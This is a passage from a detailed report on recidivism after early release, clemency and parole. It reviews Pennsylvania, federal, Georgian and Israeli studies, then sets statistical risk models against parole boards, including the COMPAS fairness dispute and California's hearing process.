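The three-year and five-year columns include only people who had been out for that long, which is why the five-year rate in the first row is higher than the overall one. Nearly everyone in the first two groups was in prison when they applied. People whose maximum term the governor shortened were already on parole, so clemency ended their supervision earlier. Most people who received pardons were not under supervision.

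Almost all of the 260 people with commuted life sentences had committed murder. On average they were 47 when they applied for clemency, more than 17 years after the crime. Over follow-up periods of up to 14 years, 61 were arrested again. About 20 of these arrests were for murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault, including four for murder. That is a low rate for released prisoners, though four murder arrests among 260 people is not trivial. The study has no comparison group, and it misses arrests outside Pennsylvania. But an arrest is not proof of a crime. Renninger could find out how the case ended for 141 of the 346 people rearrested across all four groups. Of those cases, 30 percent ended in dismissal or acquittal and 18 percent in a state prison sentence.

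Older people were rearrested less often. Among those whose maximum term the governor shortened, 17.6 percent of people aged 48 or over were rearrested, compared with 31.7 percent of younger people. Among people with commuted life sentences, the rate was 21.9 percent for those aged 32 or over and 36.4 percent for those under 32, a group of only 22. This suggests that someone released from a life sentence at 70 would be a lower risk than Renninger's typical 47-year-old, but the study gives no separate figure for people that old.

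Renninger also counted how many of the arrests happened while the person would otherwise still have been in prison, which most later studies leave out. Of the 90 people who had a new arrest after the governor shortened their minimum term, 48 percent had it before the date when they would normally have expected to leave. That is about one in six of everyone in the group. Some of them might have committed a crime later instead. Even so, a recidivism rate starts counting on the day of release, so two groups can have identical three-year rates even though the public was exposed sooner to the people who left early.

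A single case can matter more to a governor than any of these rates. In the 1990s Pennsylvania's governor commuted the life sentence of Reginald McFadden after the Board of Pardons voted four to one in favour. Within 90 days of his release McFadden attacked three people and killed two. Hancock and Oxholm write in *Pardons and Public Safety* that the case decided the next election for governor. It also led to a change in the state constitution, which since 1997 has required a unanimous board vote before a governor can commute a life sentence. Hancock and Oxholm believe the case contributed to the steep fall in clemency over the following 20 years.

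The largest recent group of commutations is too new to judge. On 17 and 19 January 2025, President Biden commuted the sentences of nearly 2,500 people, 2,120 of them in prison. FWD.us' *Early Outcomes* (2025), a brief from a group that had called for the commutations, reports an average reduction of nearly eight years. Almost all of the 2,120 had drug convictions, and nearly 1,400 will be between 30 and 49 when they leave. Most were due out during 2025, so nobody can calculate a three-year reoffending rate before 2028. That rate will be a better test of commutation than Oregon's figures, because these people gained years rather than months, and many are young enough that age alone will not keep them from reoffending.

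### Pardons granted and refused

Hancock and Oxholm mainly studied a different group, people who asked Pennsylvania for a pardon over roughly a decade from 2008. They work for Philadelphia Lawyers for Social Equity, which wants the state to grant many more pardons. Volunteers searched the state's court records for 1,082 people who received a pardon and 1,955 who did not. Of those pardoned, 12 (1.1 percent) had a later conviction, compared with 105 (5.4 percent) of those refused. Judges sent four of the pardoned people and 49 of those refused to jail or prison. One person in each group was convicted of a crime of violence, as the state defines it.

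Only 23 of the people pardoned were in prison at the time, so the study is weak evidence about release. It is better evidence about the Board of Pardons' judgement. The people the board favoured reoffended less than those it refused, either because it chose well or because a pardon helps people find work and stay out of trouble. Hancock and Oxholm also wonder whether a refusal makes some applicants despair and reoffend. The great majority of the people refused had no later conviction either, and from this they infer that the board turned away an enormous number of safe applicants. They are right, but this is a criticism of the board only if it refused those applicants because it thought they were unsafe. A board may also refuse a pardon because of how serious the crime was.

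A weakness of the comparison is that the researchers found no court record for 387 of the people refused a pardon and counted them all as not reconvicted. When the state courts' office checked 30 of these names, it found records for 28. Leaving out the 387 raises the reconviction rate for people refused a pardon from 5.4 to 6.7 percent, which is still low.

### Home confinement

In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law that let the Bureau of Prisons send people home earlier and for longer than usual. Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, reports in *CARES Act Home Confinement Three Years Later* (2023) that by late May 2023 the Bureau had moved 13,204 people home under the Act and that police had arrested 22 of them (0.17 percent) for a new offence. He calls the programme a "resounding success" and wants Congress to treat it as a model.

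The programme seems to have gone well, but 0.17 percent is not comparable to the reoffending rates above. The people counted were still serving their sentences, with curfews, electronic monitors and random drug tests, and they needed permission to leave the house. The figure also leaves out anything they did after their sentences ended, which is when most studies of reoffending start. Some people had been at home for three years and others for much less, and 3,627 were still there when the Bureau did the count.

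The Bureau had also chosen them carefully. They had to be medically vulnerable and have a clean disciplinary record for a year, a workable release plan and a minimum risk score (later minimum or low), and they could not have violent, sexual or terrorism-related convictions. A further 499 people went back to prison for breaking the rules: 296 for using drugs or alcohol, 113 for technical breaches such as missing a check-in call, and 90 for not staying where they were supposed to be. In all, 3.9 percent of the group went back. Returning someone who has started using drugs again may well prevent a later arrest, so the low arrest figure is partly a result of strict supervision.

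The Federal Bureau of Prisons (2024) published a more careful study by one of its researchers, Jason Gwinn, who also followed people after their sentences ended. Within a year of leaving custody, 3.6 percent of the CARES Act group had been arrested again or had returned to federal prison, compared with 13 percent of everyone else who had left. Gwinn then matched people from the CARES Act group with others who were similar in risk level, security level, history of violence, recent misconduct, sentence length, health and several other respects. The rates for the matched groups were 3.7 and 5 percent, a much smaller gap but still too large to be chance. For violent arrests the rates were 0.9 and 1.3 percent, a difference that could be chance.

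Even the small remaining gap may not be due to the CARES Act. The people in Gwinn's comparison group had not necessarily spent time in home confinement before release, and he reports in a footnote that the difference disappeared when he also matched people on home confinement. So the extra time at home that the Act made possible did not measurably reduce reoffending. Home confinement in general might reduce it, or the Bureau might be good at picking people it can trust at home.

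Gwinn also compared how people did while they were still at home. In the matched groups, 4.2 percent of the CARES Act group and 1.3 percent of the others failed, meaning that they had a new arrest or went back to prison. The CARES Act group spent longer at home and so had more time to fail, which is a likelier explanation for the gap than chance. Gwinn says the gap could be chance because the sample was small, but it contained 4,511 pairs. His statistical model took account of time at home, and the remaining difference was not significant. Longer home confinement means that more people will go back to prison for breaking its rules, so counting each of them as a failure will make the policy look worse than it is. Gwinn found matches for only 4,511 of the 12,066 people in the CARES Act group for this comparison, so the results may not apply to the rest.

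### First Step Act releases

According to the Bureau, 44,673 people left its prisons under the First Step Act between 2020 and January 2024, and 9.7 percent of them had a new arrest or had returned to federal prison. The equivalent figure for everyone released in 2019 was 44.8 percent. Bhati (2024) explains in *First Step Act*, an analysis for the think tank Council on Criminal Justice, that the two figures can't simply be compared because people released under the Act had lower risk scores and many had been out for a much shorter time.

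Avinash Bhati had no individual records, so he worked from published totals. He estimated a reoffending rate of 21.5 percent for people released before the Act took effect who were at the same PATTERN levels and had been out for a similar time. By this estimate, people released under the Act reoffended 55 percent less than the earlier group, and their rates were lower at each of the four risk levels.

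Bhati doesn't claim that the Act caused the whole difference. About 54 percent of people released under it had completed at least one programme designed to reduce reoffending, but he thinks programmes alone are unlikely to have had so large an effect, and the people who took them may have been the most motivated. The pandemic also disrupted policing and the courts, and the two groups were not free over the same months. If short-staffed police made fewer arrests, the rate would fall even if people behaved no better.

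Matching people by risk level is also imprecise. Bhati's method treats a man with 7 points on PATTERN's general scale and a man with 38 as equally risky, because both are classed as low risk. If people released under the Act tended to be near the bottom of each level, they would have reoffended less than his comparison group for that reason alone. The 2019 releases also included people whose violent or sexual convictions would have barred them from earning credits.

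About 31 percent of the recorded reoffending among people released under the Act up to 2022 was technical violations, so the share who had a new arrest for a crime was lower than the recorded 9.7 percent, probably around 7 percent.

### How much is selection?

The table compares three of these groups both with all other releases and with people who had similar recorded characteristics. Percentages are rounded.

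| Group | Outcome | Released early | All or ordinary releases | Similar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, up to six months early | New arrest within three years | 46 | 44 | 52 |
| CARES Act home confinement | New arrest or return within a year of leaving custody | 4 | 13 | 5 |
| First Step Act releases | New arrest or return, varying periods | 10 | 45 | 22 |

In the two federal groups, most of the apparent benefit disappears when people released early are compared with similar people, though in the First Step Act case some of it was due to the shorter follow-up. Oregon's result moves in the opposite direction because the state released people near the end of their terms, who happened to be at higher risk than average. Any remaining gap is best read as an upper limit on how much good early release could have done, because the researchers could match people only on recorded facts. If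 officials acted on something else they noticed about a person, such as a supportive family, the gap includes its influence as well as the effect of release.

Parole boards may well be able to tell which prisoners are riskier to release. *How Should Inmates Be Released from Prison?*, by the economist Ilyana Kuziemko, found evidence of this in an unusual event in Georgia. In March 1981 the governor ordered the state's prisons to free several hundred beds for people held in overcrowded local jails. Officials listed nonviolent prisoners by the release dates the parole board had already set, and on 18 March they released everyone on the list with up to about a year left. Because the board had not chosen when these people left, Kuziemko could test whether those it had wanted to keep longer were in fact riskier.

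Among the 519 people she studied, those the board had wanted to hold longer were more likely to return to prison. When she compared people who had served the same time, each extra month the board had recommended went with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of returning within three years. For example, if two men were both released after 12 months, and the board had recommended 14 months for one and 18 for the other, the second would have been about 14 percentage points more likely to return. Most of this pattern remained when she allowed for age, criminal record, offence and employment, so the board apparently knew something that those facts did not capture. The sample is small and limited to nonviolent offenders in one state more than 40 years ago. Still, it is direct evidence that a parole board can select well, and a reason to expect that parolees' lower reoffending in places like Louisiana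 is partly due to the board's choices.

### What release itself does

To measure the effect of release, a researcher needs similar people who left prison at different times by chance. Kuziemko found a second source of such differences in Georgia's parole guidelines. The board gave each prisoner points for his background, with more points meaning a lower risk, and a grid converted the points and the seriousness of the crime into a recommended term. At certain scores the recommended term dropped abruptly. For example, a man with nine points got a noticeably shorter recommendation than an otherwise similar man with eight. The nine-point men went back to prison more often than the eight-point men, although their scores marked them as slightly lower risk.

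Kuziemko studied 17,373 people admitted after 1995 and released before 2006, and estimated that each extra month in prison lowered the chance of returning within three years by 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 34 percent. If the effect were the same for every month, releasing someone six months early would add about 8 points to that chance, but she warns that this is unlikely. The estimate also comes from people convicted of less serious crimes. The estimate from the 1981 release was larger, at about 3.3 points a month, but much less certain.

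Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, which studied parole decisions by Israeli judges between 2005 and 2008. The judges refused parole more often the more cases they had heard since their last break, perhaps because they were tired or hungry. Because a prisoner's place in the queue was largely arbitrary, it worked much like a lottery. Prisoners whose places gave them a better chance of release were less likely to be back in prison by 2013.

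Critics of earlier work on the same courts have argued that the order of cases was not arbitrary. Prisoners with lawyers may have tended to appear soon after a break, and judges may have planned their sessions in ways that produced the same pattern without any tiredness. Meier and colleagues found that their result held separately for prisoners with and without lawyers, and they found little sign that session planning explained it. The size of the effect is harder to believe. It implies that parole lowered a borderline prisoner's chance of returning to prison by about 60 percentage points, when only 42 percent of the whole group returned. That would be possible only if borderline prisoners were much more likely than average to return when judges refused them parole. The study is better evidence that parole did not raise these prisoners' chance of returning than it is of how much parole lowered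 it.

Meier and colleagues also summarise research from other countries, which doesn't settle the matter. Studies in France, Argentina and Australia found that people who wore electronic tags instead of going to prison reoffended less, by 11 percent in France and by around half in the other two. But these people avoided prison altogether, along with its stigma. In Michigan, people who spent their entire sentence in prison were more likely to reoffend. Research on the effect of prison itself found that it made people worse in Texas and better in Norway.

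The differences may be real. Prison conditions vary, and Israeli prisons at the time held up to ten men in a cell. Supervision after release also varies. Israeli parolees had to report to the police every month, while people released without supervision do not. For now, releasing people a few months early could modestly raise or lower reoffending, depending on the place. This effect is small compared with the differences between people. Even on Georgia's figures, six months would change a man's chance of returning by about 8 percentage points, while the chance of a new arrest or return differs by 68 points between men at PATTERN's minimum and high risk levels.

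The chance of early release may matter more than the exact release date. From 1998, Georgia required people convicted of certain crimes, mostly robbery and assault, to serve at least 90 percent of their sentences. Many had already been serving nearly that much, so their average time served rose by only about two months relative to other prisoners. But they lost the chance of getting out much sooner. Kuziemko found that they then broke more prison rules, completed fewer programmes and reoffended more after release than prisoners the change did not affect. Based on her other findings, the extra two months should have slightly reduced their reoffending. She estimates that ending parole for everyone in Georgia would have raised the prison population by about 10 percent and also increased crime.

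A later study of a similar law reached the same conclusion. According to an opinion article on the government news site GCN (2024), people sentenced just after the law took effect were 4.8 percentage points more likely to return to prison within three years than people sentenced just before, an increase of 23 percent. Louisiana's near-total ban on parole applies to people convicted after 1 August 2024, so researchers will eventually be able to make the same kind of comparison there.

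## Do risk scores choose more accurately and fairly than parole boards?

Georgia's parole board seems to have been able to tell which prisoners were riskier to release, but New York's record looks much worse. In *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Laqueur and Copus (2022) estimated that New York's board could have paroled more than twice as many men without increasing the share who were rearrested. Their study is the best direct evidence that a statistical model can choose better than a board, if the aim is to release the people least likely to reoffend.

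### A model against New York's board

In 2011 the New York legislature amended its parole law to make the board concentrate on rehabilitation and the risk of reoffending, and the board began using COMPAS. From 2012 to 2015 it still granted parole at only about one hearing in five. Laqueur and Copus built their own model, rather than testing COMPAS, to measure how well the board chose whom to release.

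They started with 4,168 men who left prison on parole after hearings in those years. For each man they had 91 facts, including age, race, sentence, prison, time served and a detailed history of arrests and convictions, but nothing about courses or misconduct in prison. They also knew whether he was arrested again in New York within three years, and whether it was for a violent felony.

The model combines several methods. One is a random forest, which builds a thousand decision trees and pools their results. Each tree repeatedly splits the men into groups by facts such as age or past burglaries. Laqueur and Copus, unlike Burgess, tested their predictions on men whose records they had not used to fit the model. They divided the parolees into ten groups and predicted each group's outcomes with a model fitted only to the other nine. The AUC was 0.79 for any arrest and about 0.72 for a violent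 felony arrest, much the same as PATTERN's.

They then used the model to predict the risk of the men the board had refused. These predictions were very similar to those for the men it had paroled, but they should have been clearly higher if the board had been choosing mainly by risk. The board was refusing many low-risk men and paroling many high-risk ones.

To estimate how much better the board could have done, Laqueur and Copus ranked everyone by predicted risk and simulated releasing the lowest-risk people first. The table gives their estimates for 2015. Its last column assumes that the men the board refused were twice as risky as the model predicted.

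| | Board's decisions | Safest first | Safest first, refused men twice as risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arrest, same number released | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Violent felony arrest, same number released | 6% | 2% | 3% |
| Release rate, same arrest rates | 20% | 80% | 49% |

The claim that the board could have more than doubled its release rate comes from the last row. The arrest rate is a share of the people released, so releasing more people at the same arrest rate means more arrests. Of 1,000 applicants, the board released about 200, of whom about 66 had a new arrest. Releasing 490 at the same arrest rate would mean about 162 men with a new arrest within three years of release. Not all of those arrests would be additional, because many of these men would have left prison soon anyway. The first two rows are better evidence that the model chose well. With the same 200 releases, even the pessimistic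 estimate is 34 men with a new arrest instead of 66.

### Outcomes that nobody could see

Selection complicates this comparison too, because nobody knows whether a man who stayed in prison would have been arrested again if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a man whose age and short record favor parole tells the board he plans to find the witness who testified against him. The board refuses him, but the threat isn't among the 91 facts. The model would rate him low risk because men with similar records did well, but those men had not made threats. If the board often acts on such information, the model will underestimate the risk of the people the board refused.

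Laqueur and Copus checked for this in three ways. They first trained a similar model to predict the board's decisions and applied it to 3,642 men who had been refused and then had another hearing. If something outside the records had ruled these men out, the board should have paroled fewer of them at the next hearing than the model predicted. The model predicted that 20 percent would be paroled, and the board paroled 24 percent. But the next hearing was usually two years later, and some of the men may have changed by then.

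The most informative check compared the model's predictions with outcomes for 6,784 men whom the board refused parole and who later left prison at the end of their sentences. The predictions were accurate for any arrest but too low for violent felonies. The model predicted a violent felony rate of 9 percent, and the actual rate was 11.7 percent, about a third higher. The men were older at release than when the board refused them, but typically by only about nine months.

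The remaining check used the board's 2017 releases. That year, after critical press coverage and several new appointments, the release rate rose to 31 percent, so the board was paroling men it would previously have refused. The model predicted that 15 percent of those released would be arrested again within a year, and 17.6 percent were. If the whole error came from the additional men, their risk was about 50 percent higher than predicted. The model correctly predicted the rate of violent arrests, 3 percent.

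Doubling the refused men's predicted risk is therefore more pessimistic than any of the checks suggests. The evidence is weakest for people serving life, who never reach the end of a sentence and so could not be among the 6,784. The model's estimates for them depend heavily on lifers whom the board chose to release.

### Poor judgement or other priorities?

Only about 1 percent of the men whom New York's board paroled after a conviction for second-degree murder had a new arrest for a violent felony within three years, compared with almost 12 percent of men convicted of third-degree burglary, which typically means breaking into a shop or other building that isn't a home. The board paroled people convicted of murder slightly more often than average, but a board that cared only about risk would have released far more of them and fewer of the burglars. Parole rates for people convicted of sexual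 offences were around ten percentage points lower than other people's, although those the board released also had relatively few new arrests.

Laqueur and Copus can't tell whether the board was bad at judging risk or was giving weight to other things, as New York law allows. Even after the 2011 amendment, the board had to consider whether release would "so deprecate the seriousness of his crime as to undermine respect for law". The Vera Institute of Justice later read 168 transcripts of hearings that ended in refusal and found that most of the applicants had low COMPAS scores, and that the board had refused them because of the original crime. But other priorities can't explain everything, because even a board worried mainly about a parolee committing murder could have done better. Of the 4,168 parolees, 21 were arrested for murder. Releasing the same number of men with the lowest predicted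 risk of violence, from among those whose later records are known, would have reduced that to 14.

Experiments also suggest that people predict reoffending less accurately than models do. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated an earlier experiment in which members of the public had predicted reoffending as well as statistical algorithms did. They got the same result under similar conditions, but the algorithms did better on three other datasets. The gap was especially wide when people did not learn immediately whether each prediction was right. Parole commissioners are more experienced than the participants, but they may wait years to learn how a release turned out, and they never learn whether the people they kept in prison would have reoffended if released.

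### Does a hearing before lunch matter?

A board can also treat similar people differently for no good reason. The famous example is *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which first found that Israeli judges refused parole more often as a session went on. It covered 1,112 rulings by eight judges over 50 days. The judges heard 14 to 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped for a late-morning snack and for lunch. At the start of each session they granted about 65 percent of requests, most of which were for parole. The rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after the break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions had tired the judges, and that tired judges take the easy option of leaving a prisoner where he is.

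The finding is often cited as a reason to use computers in court, but critics have found serious problems with it. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that, according to people who took part in the hearings, prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually went last in a session. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers, but they did not report whether it shrank.

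The judges' scheduling may explain much of the rest. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who never tires, hears cases in random order and won't start a case that looks too long to finish before the break. This judge tends to leave the longer cases, which more often end in release, for the start of the next session. The simulated approval rate fell steeply within each session, much as the real one had. Glöckner also found that the original study exaggerated the fall by leaving out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. Even when the simulated judge couldn't tell how long the next case would take, the approval rate appeared to fall by about 15 points.

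Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, reviews these objections and argues that lawyers should stop citing the study as a reason to bring AI into the courts. He also cites the psychologist Daniel Lakens, who considers the effect impossibly large because, if hunger affected people this much, society would fall into "minor chaos every day at 11:45".

Newer data from the same setting suggest a smaller effect. Meier and colleagues, who include two of the original researchers, kept the cases at the end of each session and found that the approval rate fell from about 60 to about 30 percent. The argument depends on the order of cases being arbitrary, but the two papers explain that order differently. The 2011 paper says it depended on when each prisoner's lawyer arrived, while the newer one reports that, according to officials, the prison service set it at random. A prisoner's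 place in the queue may well have affected his chances, but the claim that they fell almost to zero is unreliable.

New York provides better evidence that boards are inconsistent. The release rate there rose from 20 percent in 2015 to 31 percent in 2017 and 44 percent in 2018. Laqueur and Copus compared the applicants of 2016 and 2017 on more than 100 characteristics and found only small differences. A man's chances therefore depended heavily on the year of his hearing. A score doesn't vary this way unless someone changes the formula, but it can be consistently wrong, as OxRec was in the Netherlands for seven years.

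### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about whether risk scores are fair began with an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two people arrested for petty theft in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a record of juvenile misdemeanours, had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, had shoplifted tools. Borden's COMPAS risk score was 8 out of 10, and Prater's was 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for another theft.

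The journalists also checked the scores of thousands of other people. These were defendants, not parole applicants, because Broward County used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to hold before trial. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts a medium or high score as a prediction that the person will reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
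|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated medium or high | 59% | 35% |
| Of those rated medium or high, reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, rated medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, rated low | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica based its accusation of bias on the last two rows. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, disputed the analysis by pointing to calibration, which the fourth row roughly measures. A medium or high score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

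Both sets of figures are broadly right, although ProPublica made a mistake. It meant to leave out people it had followed for less than two years, but it kept many who had already reoffended. Matias Barenstein showed in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) that this raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake also distorted the fourth row, but it had little effect on the error rates, because each is calculated only among people who reoffended or only among people who did not.

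### Why a score can't pass both tests

In a hypothetical example, 500 of the 1,000 prisoners in group A will reoffend after release, as will 400 of the 1,000 in group B. A score rates everyone high or low and is perfectly calibrated, meaning that in both groups 60 percent of people rated high reoffend and 20 percent of people rated low do. For those rates to produce 500 reoffenders in group A and 400 in group B, the score must rate 750 people high in group A and 500 in group B.

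| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high | 750 | 500 |
| Rated high and reoffend | 450 | 300 |
| Rated low | 250 | 500 |
| Rated low and reoffend | 50 | 100 |
| **False positives among people who don't reoffend** | **300 of 500 (60%)** | **200 of 600 (33%)** |
| **Reoffenders rated low** | **50 of 500 (10%)** | **100 of 400 (25%)** |

Nobody has treated the groups differently, yet a person in group A who would not reoffend is almost twice as likely to have a high rating. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) that this is unavoidable. Her result comes from a simple relationship:

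false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people rated high who reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders rated low. Group A's false positive rate is 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60 percent. If two groups have the same v but different p, their false positive rates or their values of m must also differ.

Changing the ratings only replaces one kind of unfairness with another. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 33 percent, officials would have to change about 333 of its high ratings to low. People rated low would then have a 43 percent chance of reoffending in group A and a 20 percent chance in group B. Officials who knew this would have good reason to distrust a low rating for anyone from group A.

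Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result at about the same time, as a 2017 version of Chouldechova's paper describes. Their result concerns average scores instead of high and low ratings. If a score is calibrated, two groups can't have the same average score both among people who reoffend and among people who don't, unless the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

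### What remains in dispute

This work showed that any calibrated score would have produced unequal error rates in Broward County, so COMPAS's unequal rates do not by themselves show that its designers were prejudiced or careless. Researchers still disagree about which kind of equality matters. The philosopher Robert Long argues in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. *Reprogramming Fairness*, a law journal article, instead proposes a rule for sentencing algorithms that equalises error rates between races, modelled on affirmative action in university admissions.

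Long's side has a good argument, because a group's false positive rate depends on who else in the group is arrested. Suppose the police arrest 500 more people from group A, all rated low, of whom 100 will reoffend. The group's false positive rate falls from 60 to 33 percent, the same as group B's, but nobody's score has changed and the 300 people wrongly rated high are no better off. It would be strange if a score became fair because the police had arrested more low-risk people. But if a high rating keeps people in prison, the mistakes harm real people, since 300 in group A and 200 in group B are held who would have done no harm. Someone who thinks the difference in base rates results from past injustice can reasonably object to adding to that injustice.

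Risk scores aren't automatically calibrated either. In Broward County, 61 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, but only 47.5 percent of women did, so the same rating overstated the risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

The choice between these measures matters less when risk scores are compared with a real board. In New York between 2012 and 2015, the board paroled white men at about 22 percent of their hearings, Hispanic men at 19 percent and Black men at 18 percent. Laqueur and Copus found that releasing the safest first could have removed this gap while keeping almost all of the increase in releases. However, equalising the rates would presumably require different cut-offs for different races, and New York's board is not legally allowed to take race into account. The result shows how much room for improvement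 there was, but the board could not simply have adopted it as policy.

### Arrests, jobs and other inputs

All of these tests use arrest records to measure who reoffended. Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 people in each of two neighbourhoods commit a crime, but the police arrest 300 of those offenders in one and 200 in the other. A model trained on arrests will rate people from the first neighbourhood as riskier. If researchers then check it against arrests, they will find it well calibrated.

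This problem is more serious for some crimes than for others. Laqueur and Copus cite research showing that the police enforce drug laws unequally. For violent crime, surveys of victims suggest that the racial gap in arrests mostly reflects who commits the offences. That is a reason to predict violent arrests instead of all arrests, though doing so doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, as PATTERN's violent scale shows.

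Past arrests cause the same trouble when a model uses them as an input. If the police have stopped Black men more often, a Black man with six arrests may have committed fewer crimes than a white man with six. Laqueur and Copus argue that including race can make a model fairer, because the model can then learn that the same record is weaker evidence of risk for one group than for the other. Their estimates were much the same when they left race out.

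Employment raises a different problem. According to ProPublica, the COMPAS formula considers a person's education and whether he has a job. People with jobs may reoffend less. But someone can be out of work because a factory closed or because employers won't hire anyone with a conviction, and if that raises his score, he may stay in prison partly because he is poor. Leaving employment out would make the score slightly less accurate. Statisticians can measure how much accuracy it adds, but whether the added accuracy justifies keeping someone in prison partly for being poor is a moral question.

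### Youth

Age had the strongest influence on COMPAS scores in ProPublica's analysis. Among defendants with similar records and the same outcome, those under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, and 6.4 times as likely on the violence scale. Black defendants were 1.45 times as likely as white ones to get such a score, and 1.77 times as likely on the violence scale. Age may also explain much of the difference between the scores of Borden and Prater, whom ProPublica presented as an example of racial bias, because Borden was 23 years younger.

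Young people reoffend more, so a score that ignored age would be less accurate. It would also overstate the danger of older prisoners, and more of them would stay in prison. But although youth raises a risk score, it lessens blame. American courts have long regarded young people as less responsible for their crimes and more capable of change. Partly for these reasons, the U.S. Supreme Court in 2005 barred the death penalty for crimes committed before age 18, and in 2012 barred mandatory life sentences without parole for those crimes.

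Suppose a 44-year-old plans a robbery and persuades his 19-year-old nephew to drive the car. Four years later both are in federal prison with identical records. Most people would say the nephew deserves the milder punishment. But his youth counts against him on PATTERN's general scale, which gives him 21 more points than his uncle for his age, more than any man can remove by taking courses.

Being young can make someone less to blame for a crime but more likely to commit another, though these two effects don't always conflict. Someone who killed at 17 and applies for parole at 50 was less to blame because he was young, and he is less dangerous now that he is older. The conflict is sharpest for people who are still young when officials score them. It can also last for decades if a tool counts age at first arrest, because a boy arrested at 13 will still have those points in middle age.

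### Safest first

A well-tested model can rank people by their chance of a new arrest better than New York's board did, and it will treat identical records alike. It can also be fairer between races than the decisions it replaces. These advantages don't automatically extend to whatever score a board has bought. In Broward County, COMPAS scored only about 0.64 on a measure much like the AUC, well below Laqueur and Copus's model, which was built on New York's own data. A board that already chooses reasonably well, as Georgia's seems to have done in 1981, would also have less to gain.

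Laqueur and Copus see their model as a way to diagnose problems with the parole board, and they do not recommend letting it make the decisions. Laqueur told UC Davis Health's *Artificial intelligence could aid in evaluating parole decisions* (2023) that she hoped the predictions would help reform. The two researchers also estimated the effect of releasing everyone, and on their figures the board's refusals improved safety very little. They predicted that 35 percent would have had a new arrest within three years instead of 31 percent, and 8 percent a new violent felony arrest instead of 6.9 percent.

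Someone could accept all these numbers and still reject the policy of releasing the safest people first. In New York, that policy would free most people convicted of murder once they had served their minimum terms and hold many burglars to the end of their sentences. Defenders can argue that the judge already allowed for the seriousness of the crime when setting the minimum, so a board that refuses parole because of the crime punishes it twice. Opponents can reply that the judge also set a maximum, and that the law let the board decide how much of the time in between a person should serve.

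The disagreement is about what punishment is for, and a more accurate model would not resolve it. Researchers can train a model to predict arrests because police records eventually show who was arrested, but nothing that happens after a prisoner leaves will show whether he deserved to be released.

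## How do boards judge whether someone has changed?

Boards judge change mainly from a prisoner's file and a conversation with him. Much of the research on these conversations comes from California, which in 2012 held about a third of the Americans serving life with a chance of parole. The public there can read a transcript of each hearing. The law professor Kristen Bell writes in *California Parole Hearings Weighted Against People of Color, Those Without Private Attorneys* that Georgia treats parole decisions as state secrets.

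### What happens at a hearing

Two officials run a California parole hearing: a commissioner, whom the governor appoints, and a deputy from the civil service. They meet the prisoner in a small room at his prison, usually for one to three hours. *Predicting Parole Grants* (Young, Mukamal and Favre-Bulle, 2016) reports that the commissioner covers the crime and what led to it, and the deputy covers courses and misconduct. They also ask where he will live, who will employ him and how he will stay off drugs. His lawyer attends, and a prosecutor and the victim or the victim's relatives may speak. His family and friends can send letters but may not attend. The officials then clear the room, talk for 20 to 30 minutes and announce a decision. If they refuse parole, the next hearing is in 15 years, unless they find clear evidence that public safety allows a shorter wait of three to ten years.

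Before the hearing, a board psychologist rates the prisoner's risk of violence using a checklist called the HCR-20. Commissioners must also give great weight to the prisoner's youth at the time of the crime, if they were young then, and special consideration to old age, according to the state corrections department's *The Parole Hearing Process*.

Laqueur and Venancio's *A Computational Analysis of California Parole Suitability Hearings* quotes the board's executive officer, Jennifer Shaffer, who described the purpose of the hearing as finding out "Who were you then? Who are you today, and what's the difference?" PATTERN can record that a man finished drug treatment, but a commissioner can ask him why he started using drugs, what he would do if his brother offered him some, and whether he is back in touch with the daughter he neglected. Commissioners also consider how long his good conduct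 has lasted and what prison staff and victims think of him. State regulations list 15 factors for them to weigh, including remorse and a stable social history, which count in his favour, and an especially cruel crime, which counts against him.

### Can the crime alone justify a refusal?

In 1971 Sandra Lawrence shot and stabbed Rubye Williams, the wife of her former lover. She hid for 11 years, then surrendered, turned down a plea bargain for two years in prison, and received a life sentence for murder. In prison she earned two degrees and had no serious disciplinary record. From 1993, five psychologists conducted 12 evaluations of her and concluded that she was no longer a significant danger. The parole board approved her release four times between 1993 and 2005, but the sitting governor overruled it each time. In 2004 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger wrote that the killing alone was reason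 enough to consider her a risk.

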